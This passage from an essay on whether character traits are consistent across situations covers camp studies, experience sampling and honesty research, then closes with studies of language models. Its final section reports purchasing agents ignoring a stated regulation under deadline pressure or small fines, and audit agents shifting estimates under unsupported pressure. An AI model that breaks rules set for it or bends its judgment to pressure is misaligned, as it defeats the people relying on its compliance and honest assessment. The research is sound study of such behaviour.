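All four averages in the first column were statistically significant, but in the second column the averages for whining and prosocial talk were not. The researchers could not calculate a five-situation figure for physical aggression because only one child all summer was physically aggressive after an adult's praise. The second column shows that the patterns did not depend only on the difference between pleasant and unpleasant events. Some children reliably reacted worse to a warning than to teasing, while others did the reverse.

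Two campers became textbook examples. Child 9 scored more than 2 for verbal aggression when an adult warned them, but was less aggressive than the average camper when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child approached in a friendly way, and not particularly aggressive after a warning. Averaged over the five situations, the two scored about the same, according to Macmillan's *Personality in context*.

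Invented figures for a similar pair make the arithmetic easier to follow:

| Situation | Child A, first set | Child A, second set | Child B, first set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another child teases | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Adult warns | 2.0 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Adult punishes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Another child approaches | −0.5 | −0.9 | 1.5 |
| Adult praises | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

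Child A's two profiles correlate .94 with each other, so the pattern is stable. The first-set profiles of A and B correlate −1, because B is above their shared average in exactly the situations where A is below it. A is three standard deviations more aggressive than B when warned by an adult, and B is two standard deviations more aggressive than A when another child approaches in a friendly way. A counselor who knew only the averages would treat the two children alike, and would miss the possibility that A has a problem with authority and B with other children's company.

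The evidence for signatures is much weaker for any single child than for the group. With only five situations, a correlation has to reach about .88 to be unlikely to occur by chance. Child 9's stability of .89 is just above that, while Child 28's is only .49. The campers were also in treatment, and the researchers observed them in one place for one summer, so the results don't show whether a child who explodes at a counselor's warning also explodes at a teacher's.

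Unfortunately for the dispute about virtue, the pattern was least stable for prosocial talk, the behavior on the list closest to kindness. The camp study gives good evidence that children have characteristic ways of being aggressive, but only weak evidence that they have characteristic ways of being nice to people.

Mischel and Shoda also returned to the 63 Carleton College students, whose belief that they were consistently conscientious had turned out in 1982 to be unrelated to their consistency across situations. The if–then pattern of conscientious behavior had an average stability of nearly .5 among students who thought of themselves as consistent, and close to zero among the others. Mischel came to think that the students had been right about themselves and that psychologists had measured the wrong kind of consistency. However, the reanalysis came more than a decade after the study,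 and a student who says "I'm consistent" may mean several things.

### Signatures in the defense of virtue

The philosophers Daniel Russell, in 2009, and Nancy Snow, in 2010, used the cognitive-affective system to defend an Aristotelian view of character. Doris and Harman counted a person as inconsistent when her behavior changed between situations that looked alike to an experimenter. If her behavior depends on what the situations mean to her, they may have been wrong to call her inconsistent. The system also fits the Aristotelian view that a virtue includes judgment and feeling as well as conduct, since Mischel and Shoda's units are judgments, feelings and goals.

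On this approach, a character trait is a cluster of such units that tend to become active together. Christian Miller gives the example of his fear of rats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The fear is connected to a belief that rats carry diseases and a desire not to catch any, and the whole cluster becomes active whether he meets the rat in his bedroom, at the office or by a pool. Honesty could work the same way. An honest woman might dislike misleading people, believe that others rely on her word, and be quick to notice when silence would deceive. Together these could make her truthful in a shop, on a tax form and in an argument with her sister.

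Miller has two doubts about how much this helps. First, the model allows for such broad clusters but doesn't imply that people have them. The woman's dislike of misleading people might become active only with friends. She would still have an if–then signature, but Doris would call it a set of local traits. Second, even if most people do have broad clusters, these might be vices or mixed traits. Doris and Harman could therefore accept most of what Mischel and Shoda say and still argue that few people are virtuous.

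The camp study supports this doubt. Its main finding, that children reacted in stable but different ways to different kinds of situation, is close to what Doris's theory of local traits predicts. Mischel and Shoda point out that stable if–then patterns limit how far people can keep the same rank order across situations. If A is more aggressive than B after a warning but less aggressive after a friendly approach, and both differences last, then even careful measurement will not show that either child is more aggressive in every situation.

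The study also did not test whether a child who seemed inconsistent was responding consistently to what the situations meant to him, which is the part of the theory that Russell and Snow need most. Its five kinds of situation came from distinctions that people at the camp commonly made, and the observers applied them to every child. This was a sensible precaution, because a researcher who decides afterward what each situation meant to each child can make any behavior look consistent.

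Miller also doubts whether the theory does more than rename beliefs, desires and abilities. He quotes the psychologist John Johnson, who complained in 1999 that its supporters were content to "merely re-label common sense concepts with jargon". The complaint is fair about the list of units, since parents have always known that one child can't stand criticism and another can't stand being left out, but it is less fair about the measurements. No one could have known from common sense that the patterns would be more than twice as stable for verbal aggression as for prosocial talk. Defenders of virtue also have little reason to mind if the ideas are old. Some situationists had suggested that people's own beliefs and desires explain much less of their conduct than they think, so a successful psychological theory built out of beliefs and desires is welcome.

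### Traits as distributions

Fleeson started from people's average behavior, whereas Mischel and Shoda wanted to find the patterns behind the average. To study average behavior, he used experience sampling, in which people report several times a day what they are doing, thinking or feeling at that moment. The method still relies on self-report, but as Barrett (2001) explains, it doesn't require people to remember or summarize. For example, they report how talkative they are being now, and the researcher calculates the average. On an ordinary questionnaire, they would have to judge for themselves whether they are talkative in general.

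Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality: Traits as Density Distributions of States* (2001) reports three studies in which students rated their current behavior about five times a day for two to three weeks. They used scales for the Big Five traits, rating, for example, how extraverted they were being from 1 to 7. The ratings over the whole period show how often each student acted at each level of a trait. Fleeson calls this a density distribution, and it has a center, a width and a shape.

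The distributions were so wide that the typical student regularly acted at nearly every level of every trait. Fleeson reports in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that people's behavior varied as much from moment to moment as their emotions did. He also found that within-person variation, the spread of one person's moments around that person's own average, was larger than between-person variation, the spread of different people's averages around the group average. If differences between people account for a quarter of all the variation, which is within the range Bauditz and colleagues cite, the standard deviation within a person is about 1.7 times the standard deviation between people.

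By contrast, Fleeson found that each person's average barely changed from one week to another. The two weeks' averages correlated at about .9, which is among the highest correlations in psychology. Averaging many reports produces this stability even when behavior varies from moment to moment. If a quarter of the variation lies between people, two reports taken at random from each person will correlate at .25. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two averages of 35 reports each, or five a day for a week, will then correlate at .92.

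The width of a person's distribution was also stable, so some people are reliably more changeable than others, apparently in part because they react more strongly to their surroundings. Students' extraversion rose and fell with the time of day and the number of people present, and those who responded more to these cues varied more overall. This is an if–then pattern, although the research was designed to study averages.

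In *The implications of Big Five standing for the distribution of trait manifestation* (2009), Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher combined fifteen experience-sampling studies with more than 800 participants to test whether ordinary personality questionnaires predict these averages. They do, with correlations between .42 and .56. These are higher than Mischel's personality coefficient of .20 to .30, largely because the questionnaires were predicting averages rather than single acts. But Mischel's objection applies here too, since the same people filled in the questionnaires and the reports. Someone who likes to think of herself as organized may give herself a 6 at every prompt, regardless of how she has behaved.

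Reports from adjacent weeks also can't show how long an average lasts. Shryock, Condon and Weston found that with about 14 reports per person, people's average emotions correlated .50 with their averages a year later. This is lower than .9 partly because there were fewer reports. But if a quarter of the variation in emotion lay between people and their averages stayed fixed, 14 reports should give a correlation of about .82. People's typical feelings therefore probably drift over a year. It is unclear whether typical behavior drifts less.

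*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) combines this approach with Mischel's. It treats a trait as having a descriptive part, which is the distribution of a person's behavior, and an explanatory part, which is whatever produces that distribution, such as the person's goals, beliefs and interpretations of events. A man may be talkative at work because he wants to be liked there and quiet at home because he feels no need to impress anyone. His extraversion consists of the full range of his behavior together with the goals and beliefs behind it.

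This theory makes traits much harder to disprove. Someone who behaves in thoroughly inconsistent ways doesn't have the trait under Bauditz and colleagues' definition. But under Fleeson's definition, everybody has some degree of every trait, because everybody's behavior has some distribution, however wide. Researchers can still test whether the distributions differ between people and remain stable, and whether the goals and beliefs that produce them can be identified.

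### How both sides could be right

These figures are the basis for Fleeson's view that situationists and defenders of traits were both right. A person's average behavior is an excellent guide to how she will behave over the next month, but a poor guide to how she will behave at a particular moment. To predict that, it would be better to study how people respond to the situation she will be in.

Fleeson also thought that people keep their rank order only to a limited degree when their behavior changes across situations. Correlations between behavior in single situations seldom exceed .3 to .4, so in his view the most talkative people at a party are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. This seems to contradict Funder, who expected the most talkative person at the party to be the most talkative in the queue too. If talkativeness is normally distributed in both settings and correlates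 .35 between them, about 61 of the 100 more talkative people at a party of 200 would still be in the more talkative half elsewhere, but the most talkative person at the party would probably not rank first again. Fleeson's version is more accurate about the most talkative person, while Funder's example works better as a claim about talkative people in general.

This account convincingly settles the dispute between psychologists, but not the one between philosophers, because people could have stable averages and still lack the global traits that Doris doubts. Wide variation in behavior is also more compatible with some traits than with others. An extravert who is silent for an hour is still an extravert, but someone who routinely acted at every level of honesty, from scrupulous to fraudulent, would not be honest, however steady their average.

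### What "honest" promises

Two hypothetical people, Nora and Owen, each tell the truth on 95 percent of the occasions when they could gain by lying. Nora's lies are scattered at random, while Owen lies on every expense claim and nowhere else.

| Kind of occasion | Share of all occasions | Nora truthful | Owen truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With friends and family | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| With colleagues | 35% | 95% | 100% |
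| Claiming expenses | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Average | | 95% | 95% |

Fleeson's method would give Nora and Owen the same average. Owen's average would be steadier, as long as his weeks contained the same mix of occasions. He would also have the more stable if–then signature, since Nora has no pattern. But his employer would not call him honest. By Doris's definition of a global trait, Nora comes closer to having the virtue of honesty, because she is very likely to tell the truth in every kind of situation on the list.

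A stable average can therefore come from purely local traits. Doris's point about regular lives applies to experience sampling as much as to casual acquaintance, because a student's lectures, friends and meals are much the same from one week of term to the next. If Owen moved to a sales job in which expense claims made up 30 percent of his occasions, his average would fall to 70 percent without any change in his character, while Nora's would stay the same.

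When people call someone honest, they are usually making a promise about the worst figure in the column, and an average puts only a loose limit on that. If someone is truthful on a proportion *m* of all occasions, and one kind of situation makes up a share *w* of them, the lowest possible rate of truthfulness in that situation is

1 − (1 − *m*)/*w*

or zero, if the result is negative. With an average of 95 percent, the rate among friends and family must be at least 92 percent, because a lower rate there would pull the average down. For expense claims the minimum is zero. The rarer the situation, the less the average reveals about it, and serious temptations and determined authorities are rare. Five reports a day for two weeks could establish very precisely how someone usually behaves without including a single occasion like Milgram's laboratory.

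An if–then signature is more useful here because it shows in which situations a person fails. Owen's manager can ask for receipts and trust him with everything else. But Owen's signature covers only the kinds of situation in which someone has observed him. To predict how he would handle a loan from a friend, the manager has to guess why he cheats on expenses. In *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel report that people reason this way, using another person's stable pattern of behavior to infer motives and then traits. Owen will probably repay his friend if he cheats on expenses because he resents the company, but he may not if he cheats whenever he thinks nobody will check.

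Whether the exceptions count against a person also depends on the reason for the pattern. A receptionist at a women's refuge may tell the truth to everyone except violent husbands who ask whether their wives are inside. Her signature has the same shape as Owen's, since both are completely truthful in most situations and never truthful in one, but most people would still call her honest.

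## How consistent moral behavior is in daily life

Fleeson found stable averages for traits such as extraversion. Moral behavior might depend more on circumstances, because honesty and kindness often require sacrifice, while being talkative seldom requires much. Over the past decade or so, psychologists have tested this with diaries, wearable recorders, ratings by acquaintances and repeated cheating games.

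### Reports and recordings from ordinary days

Peter Meindl, Eranda Jayawickreme, R. Michael Furr and William Fleeson (2015) used experience sampling to study moral behavior, collecting 4,075 observations in two studies. In one, college students reported on their behavior for nine days, including whether they had tried to make someone believe something they knew to be false. Some students consistently reported better behavior than others, by several measures of consistency. People's average moral behavior therefore seems to be stable too, at least by their own accounts, though they may report behaving better than they do.

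To avoid relying on self-report, Bollich, Doris (the critic of global traits) and colleagues recorded what people said for *Eavesdropping on Character* (2015). The 186 participants wore a small device that recorded for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Eleven were women with rheumatoid arthritis, 73 were healthy adults in a meditation trial, and 102 were women with breast cancer and their partners. Three coders listened to each recording and noted whether the person showed any of 14 kinds of behavior, such as apologizing, offering help, criticizing or bragging.

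People differed a great deal in how often they showed moral behaviors. On average they expressed gratitude in 3.2 percent of the recordings in which they spoke, but one woman did so in 17.5 percent and 16 people never did. The differences also lasted. In the meditation group, how often people showed a behavior on one weekend correlated .52 on average with how often they showed it on another weekend about ten weeks later. Bollich and colleagues also measured how often the same people used prepositions, articles and other morally neutral kinds of words. These habits, which hardly anyone thinks about, correlated .45, so moral behavior was about as stable as they were.

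The average conceals large differences between behaviors. These figures are for the meditation group:

| Behavior | Reliability of the coding | Correlation between weekends |
|---|---|---|
| Apologizing | .98 | .84 |
| Showing gratitude | .93 | .05 |
| Showing affection | .89 | .58 |
| Criticizing | .71 | .58 |
| Showing sympathy | .28 | .55 |
| Offering help | .27 | .83 |

The correlation of .83 in the last row is suspiciously high. If the coders' errors were independent, a score with a reliability of .27 could correlate at most about .27 with the score from another weekend. But the same coders listened to both of a person's weekends, so a coder who tended to hear offers of help would have made the same participants look helpful both times. The .83 therefore probably reflects the coders' consistency as well as the participants'. This doesn't undermine the overall result, because the six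 behaviors with the most reliable coding still had an average correlation of about .5.

The correlations' implications for character are less certain. The recorder couldn't pick up cheating, and some behaviors it did pick up, such as optimism and sarcasm, have little to do with being a good person. Correlations between different behaviors were also modest, averaging .26 in absolute value. Bollich and colleagues acknowledge that people may have behaved consistently because their situations stayed the same, which is Doris's point about regular lives.

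### Truthfulness from one conversation to the next

In 2025, a team of psychologists and philosophers at Wake Forest University published six studies of truthfulness with 2,797 participants. They defined truthfulness as a tendency to express one's beliefs accurately and without misleading anyone. By this definition, someone who sincerely passes on a false rumor is still being truthful.

In one study, 181 people reported on their conversations twice a day for three weeks. They rated what they had said, how much they had wanted the other person to know the truth, and whether they thought being truthful was right. Differences between people accounted for 52 percent of the variation in these ratings, and the rest was within each person. Two reports taken at random from each person would therefore correlate at about .52. Differences between people account for less of the variation in the Big Five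 personality traits, at 18 to 33 percent.

In another study, 199 people each recalled up to ten occasions on which they had a particular goal, such as avoiding blame, impressing someone or getting out of a conversation. Differences between people accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation, so two reports from the same person would correlate at about .10, even lower than the correlation of about .20 between Hartshorne and May's single tests of honesty.

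The two results differ so much partly because the researchers chose the goals to produce a wide range of truthfulness. Most real conversations give people little reason to lie, which may be part of why people look consistently truthful in daily life. The share of variation attributed to the person therefore depends on which situations a study includes. Some people also give themselves top marks out of habit, which may have raised the figure of 52 percent.

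The two studies also produced different results about when people are truthful. People who recalled giving someone negative feedback said they had been more truthful than usual, but those who reported on such conversations during the three weeks said they had been less truthful. Perhaps people tend to remember the occasions when they were frank. If so, asking them about their past honesty will make them seem more honest than they were, even if nobody deliberately misleads the researchers.

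Serious lies are also hard to study with diaries. In a third study, 543 people reviewed the previous day episode by episode, and rated themselves completely honest in 81 percent of the episodes for which they gave a rating. In *The science of honesty*, a review of the field, Shalvi, Levine and colleagues (2025) warn that serious dishonesty may be rare in everyday life. Suppose that one conversation in a hundred involves a strong temptation to lie. A person who reports on 42 conversations, the most that the three-week study allowed, would then have about a 66 percent chance of reporting no such temptation.

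### What acquaintances and coworkers notice

People who know someone well have seen far more of their behavior than a researcher can record. Erik Helzer and colleagues (2014) asked students and other adults to rate their own moral character on six traits, and had friends, relatives or acquaintances rate them on the same traits. The raters tended to agree with one another and with the people they rated, both about how good someone's character was overall and about its particular strengths and weaknesses, such as being more fair than kind.

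The raters' agreement shows that not everyone's behavior is haphazard. However, two friends who see a man at the same weekly dinner could agree perfectly about him and both be wrong about how he treats his employees. They may also agree because they have discussed him. Agreement between his sister and a business partner who had never met each other would be much better evidence of a global trait.

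Taya Cohen and colleagues (2014) compared employees' moral character with their conduct at work. They measured character with questionnaires on qualities such as self-control, concern for others and how much being moral matters to them. Employees with low scores did more things that harmed their employer or coworkers, and fewer that helped, according to both the employees themselves and their coworkers. The coworkers' reports are valuable because an employee's opinion of herself can't distort them. But coworkers miss misconduct that an employee hides well, and they see her only at work.

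One measure of how sophisticated people's moral reasoning is revealed little about the employees' character. Similarly, Hartshorne and May had found that children's knowledge of right and wrong poorly predicted whether they cheated.

### Honesty–Humility and cheating

One of the questionnaires that Cohen and colleagues used measures Honesty–Humility, a trait in the HEXACO model, which sorts personality into six broad dimensions instead of the Big Five. The other five dimensions are emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021) describes Honesty–Humility as a tendency to be fair and genuine with others, even when one could exploit them without retaliation. The trait is broader than honesty and has four parts: sincerity, fairness,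 modesty and a lack of greed. People with low scores tend to agree that they would steal a million dollars if they could never get caught, and also that they would enjoy belonging to an exclusive casino.

Private coin tosses and dice games don't reveal who lied, but researchers can still compare people with high and low scores. If *c* is the chance of winning honestly and *w* is the share of people who claim a win, the share who would claim one regardless of the outcome is

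(*w* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Suppose that heads wins a prize, and that 55 percent of people with high Honesty–Humility scores claim heads, compared with 75 percent of people with low scores. The formula gives 10 percent for the first group and 50 percent for the second, so the trait would clearly predict cheating.

Results from cheating games support the same conclusion. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes six studies, with different cheating tasks and rewards, in which people with higher Honesty–Humility cheated less. It also describes a large reanalysis that found a medium-to-large effect. This is better evidence than a correlation between two questionnaires because the games record what people do when money is at stake.

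Keller and Kiss (2024) were more skeptical about adolescents, concluding that their dishonesty is spontaneous and probably depends on the situation. They examined eight characteristics of students, including altruism, patience, grades and disruptive behavior at school, and found no consistent relationship with dishonesty. But these results don't rule out that adolescents who cheat once are more likely than others to cheat again. The students may have differed reliably in ways that none of the eight characteristics captured, and Honesty–Humility was not among the eight.

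### Lies told for someone else's benefit

A person who cares about both honesty and kindness can't always act on both. Shalvi and colleagues describe an experiment that varied who gained from a lie: the participant, a stranger with an average income, or a stranger living below the poverty line. People with higher Honesty–Humility lied less in all three cases. Shalvi and colleagues infer that such people put honesty ahead of helping others when the two conflict.

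That inference may be too general. The Wake Forest team gave 295 people a badly written essay to grade and told them that the writer wouldn't see the grades. The participants then learned that the writer had recently lost a close cousin, and graded the essay again for the writer to read. Anyone who gave higher grades the second time had probably told a kind lie. Honesty–Humility correlated .11 with such lies, and .14 in each of two earlier studies, so people with high scores were, if anything, slightly more likely to tell them. Scores on the team's own truthfulness questionnaire correlated −.07 with the lies. Neither .11 nor −.07 differed significantly from zero in this sample, but they differed significantly from each other.

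*Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* reports another exception. When a partner had fully trusted them, some people in the top tenth for Honesty–Humility lied so that the partner would not lose out. Nobody in the bottom tenth showed this pattern.

These people stayed loyal to others by saying something false. A researcher who counts every false statement as dishonest would call them inconsistent, but they may have been acting on the same concern for others that keeps them from cheating. This makes low correlations between moral behaviors harder to interpret, because some of the inconsistency could come from combining behaviors that a single good trait would not always produce.

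### The same people in three cheating games

Finding out whether the same people keep cheating takes more than one game. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025) tested 1,916 people on three occasions up to three years apart. The games included a mind game, a coin toss and a lottery. In the mind game, participants wrote down a number from one to eight, saw a random number on a screen, and received two euros if they said the numbers matched, according to VICE's *Study Says People Who Cheat Once Are Probably Going To Cheat Again*. The reward for winning was sometimes money and sometimes a way to avoid tedious work.

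Researchers can measure consistency without identifying individual liars. Suppose people play two games, each with a one-in-eight chance of an honest win, and 30 percent cheat in each. If the same people cheat both times, about 31 percent of players will claim to have won both games. If cheating in one game is unrelated to cheating in the other, about 15 percent will.

The ordinary correlation between claims would be misleading here. If the games were coin tosses instead of one-in-eight games, the claims would correlate only .23 even if the same 30 percent of players cheated each time, because honest players also win half of their tosses. Thielmann and colleagues developed a statistical model to separate cheating from luck, and found strong consistency in most of their comparisons. People with higher Honesty–Humility were more honest, and the trait was also related to how consistent people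 were. So was the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own advantage at others' expense and to hold beliefs that justify doing so. Horsten and colleagues found that the Dark Factor shares about two-thirds of its variance with low Honesty–Humility, so the two are not entirely separate predictors.

This study spanned three years, far longer than the weeks covered by the diaries and recordings, and its participants had a real incentive to lie. It is the best evidence so far that some people are reliably more honest than others when they could gain from a lie without being caught.

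The consistency that Isabel Thielmann's team found across games is weaker evidence for a global trait of honesty. In the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann explains that earlier studies had compared very different situations, whereas her team deliberately chose similar ones. In every game, people reported a chance outcome that nobody could check, and a false report brought a reward. Doris could describe the result as a stable local trait of honesty in private games, like the stable copying from answer keys that Hartshorne and May found.

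Thielmann urges caution about generalizing from one situation to another, but news coverage went well beyond what the study tested. VICE told its readers that someone willing to skip the line at a grocery store would also be willing to commit insider trading.

### A study that could settle the question

Each line of research lacks something that another has:

| Research | Kinds of situation | Real temptation | How researchers measured behavior |
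|---|---|---|---|
| Hartshorne and May | Varied | Yes | Secret records of cheating |
| Thielmann and colleagues | Similar games | Yes | Estimates from private claims |
| Bollich and colleagues | Ordinary weekends | Seldom | Sound recordings |
| Three-week truthfulness study | Ordinary conversations | Seldom | Self-report |

Hartshorne and May came closest to measuring how consistent moral behavior is in daily life nearly a century ago, but they tested only children and usually gave each kind of test once or twice. A modern study would have to follow the same adults through many real temptations of different kinds, without their noticing. For example, a shop might give a woman too much change, a client might overpay her, a form might let her claim hours she had not worked, and a stranger might need help when she was late. Each kind of temptation would have to recur, perhaps ten times over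 several years.

Researchers could then calculate two correlations, one between people's behavior on different occasions of the same kind and one between their behavior in different kinds of situations. If the first were high and the second stayed low after averaging, most people would have the local traits that Doris describes. If both were high, people would at least keep their rank order in honesty from one kind of situation to another. Researchers would also have to report how often each person acted well in the kind of situation where they did worst, because the correlations could be high even if everyone cheated half the time.

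Ten occasions of each kind would give only a rough estimate of how dependable an individual is. Someone with an 80 percent chance of acting well on each occasion would do so at least eight times out of ten only about 68 percent of the time, and someone with a 50 percent chance would do so about 5 percent of the time. With several hundred people, though, the researchers could estimate fairly well how many are dependable.

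Researchers would also need to know how participants understood the situations. A man who doesn't notice that he received too much change has not been tempted to keep it. But asking him about it immediately would reveal the test, so they might have to wait until the end of the study and rely on his memory, or find out beforehand what he regards as stealing.

The practical obstacles are serious. People who agree to take part may become suspicious and behave better than usual, while testing people who have not agreed would be hard to justify. Long gaps between tests would help, as would using existing records, such as audited expense claims. Orders from an authority would be the hardest pressure to include because researchers can't repeat Milgram's procedure in full. Someone who refuses a manager's request to backdate a form might still have obeyed in Milgram's laboratory.

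## Consistency of character in trained language models

Following adults through years of real temptations would be slow and expensive, but researchers can run something similar in an afternoon on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of examples, a step called fine-tuning, partly to give it a particular character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, describe this as a critical part of how companies prepare chatbots, though academic researchers had hardly studied it. They fine-tuned three freely available models to take on 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one.

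One common method relies on a "constitution", a written set of principles. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a user who asks whether morning or night is the better time to steal from a convenience store. A model with no safety training starts giving tips. Another model, which has access to the constitution, criticizes this answer and rewrites it as a refusal. The developers then pair the user's question with the rewritten answer and fine-tune the model on many such pairs.

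This procedure does not guarantee the same conduct in situations unlike the examples. Yet many tests of models' moral judgment rely on the assumption that the results will carry over to situations with similar moral features. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on the person–situation debate to challenge this assumption.

### Foul smells and picnics

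Shaw's team collected 30 short passages and 30 images, and divided each set equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant passage might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events that might excuse someone from ordinary duties, such as a death in the family. They put these passages before the questions of three moral tests. The first test required a choice between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The second required judging whether everyday actions were wrong, and the third required verdicts on personal conflicts that people had described on Reddit.

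A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could see how strongly it leaned toward each action. If *p* is the probability of the action that follows a moral rule and *q* the probability of the one that breaks it, their measure was

*p*/(*p* + *q*)

The worst result came from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In cases with a clearly better action, unpleasant passages lowered its score by an average of more than 30 percentage points compared with no passage. But every kind of passage lowered the score, including pleasant ones, and unpleasant passages lowered it only about 10 points more than neutral ones did. Most of the drop therefore came from having any extra text before the question, which points more to a model that is easily confused than to one made callous by a bad smell.

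GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, showed no significant effect on two of the three tests, but unpleasant passages lowered its score in the clear cases of the first test. Images shifted the scores of the two models that received them by only 1 or 2 points. The other three models have 3 or 4 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

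The passages may also have been relevant to what a language model does. When Shaw and colleagues let one model reason in writing before it answered, it wrote about what someone who had just had the experience would probably do, and suggested that the person might be in a bad mood. That is a sensible way to continue a story but a poor way to decide what is right. Reasoning reduced the passages' effect but did not remove it, and an instruction to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help.

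### Pressure from colleagues and clients

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested much newer models, giving GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and two smaller families of models the role of a senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team's estimate was about $1.95 million. After the model gave its own estimate, it received a message that someone thought the figure was too high or too low, with no new information. The objection came from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's finance chief.

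Wang measured changes as a percentage of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. Half the time, the model had also seen documents that supported the client's explanation, so the effect of evidence can be compared with the effect of pressure:

| Model | Change in the estimate with supporting documents | Extra change after the partner objected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 1 |
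| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 58 | 67 |

The last column shows how much more the estimate moved, in either direction, than it did after a neutral request to confirm it. On Alfano's account of virtue, an auditor's estimate should respond to evidence regardless of what else changes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus did well by this standard, but Gemma did badly because an unsupported objection moved its estimate as much as a set of documents did.

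The models also differed in which way they would revise an estimate. GPT-6 and Claude Opus raised some estimates when someone called them too low, but almost never lowered one when someone called it too high. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and Gemma revised their estimates in both directions. These patterns are a kind of if–then signature, and they were fairly stable when Wang ran the basic challenges to the Claude models a second time. Opus and Sonnet behaved the same way in both runs, while Haiku changed its estimate somewhat more often in the second.

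The client had the least success in changing the estimate. When the client's finance chief called it too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet did not lower it in any trial. But the reviewer from another firm moved estimates at least as much as the colleague did. The models apparently responded to whether the person objecting had a stake in the outcome, rather than whether they belonged to the firm.

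In some trials the partner mentioned that the model was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief hinted at a job with the client. The models then yielded less than when the same message ended with an unrelated remark, such as a meeting time. They were also far more likely to refer the matter upward and to mention a threat to independence. Both hints included praise for the model's work, and an earlier message of approval had by itself made the models firmer, so Wang can't attribute all of the extra firmness to the prospect of a promotion or job.

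Human auditors in earlier studies behaved differently. They gave in to superiors who wanted a misstated figure approved and, to some extent, to clients, but pressure from peers made no significant difference. Nobody has given people Wang's exact task, and the peers in the earlier studies conveyed what they thought was normal rather than asking directly for a change, so the contrast with people is only suggestive. The differences between models are solid because every model had the same task.

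### Rules that give way

A model can hold out against a client and still break a rule for its employer. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models, most of them freely available, as an office purchasing assistant. The model had to pick a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, while the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took a week. The model's instructions mentioned a state regulation on such purchases. The researchers varied its wording and the fine for ignoring it, and ran each combination 25 times. These are the percentages of runs in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

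| Model | Rule "requires" certificate, no fine mentioned | Same rule, small and unlikely fine | Neutral wording, no fine mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 |

A researcher who tried only the first version would conclude that four of these models were equally law-abiding. The second version separates Gemini from the other three. When the fine was large and likely, Gemini went back to 100 percent, so the small fine seems to have worked as a price worth paying. Grok followed the rule when the fine was small but often ignored it when the wording was neutral. Across all versions, the models' rates of choosing a certified supplier ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. That range overstates the amount of rule-breaking, because the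 certificate wasn't mandatory in one version.

Okamoto and colleagues report that a model's results in these first tests predicted how it did under other pressures, with some large exceptions. Qwen, among the most reliable models in the table, chose a certified supplier only 12 percent of the time when an employee said they knew the regulation and were making the decision themselves. GPT-OSS, which had done about as well as Qwen until then, chose one 67 percent of the time.

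When the employee mentioned an urgent deadline, none of the twelve models chose a certified supplier in more than 9 percent of runs, although GPT-OSS and Qwen had done so in at least 84 percent with neutral wording and a small fine. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked raised Qwen to 100 percent, but none of the other eleven rose above 45 percent. This looks like the behavior of the hurried seminary students, and here too there was a reason for the lapse, since the certified suppliers took a week to deliver. The difference is that the models seldom overlooked the obligation. Their answers mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of the runs in which they chose an uncertified supplier.

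### Self-descriptions and conduct

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old. The models' Big Five scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the questionnaire without any context. The researchers then told the models to imagine one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events. After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o-mini's score for neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood) rose by nearly 12 points on a scale that ends at 60, and its extraversion score fell by about 10.

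Yu and colleagues interpret such changes as a shift in personality, and think that models exaggerate the effects of life events on people. The size of the changes is uncertain, because the figures in their text and tables are hard to reconcile. Their interpretation is also open to doubt, because a model that has just read "you are recently divorced" and is then asked how often it feels sad may be correctly describing a recently divorced person, without any change in its own personality.

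*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work by Tosato and colleagues, who found that models' questionnaire scores also depend on the wording and order of the items and on the conversation so far.

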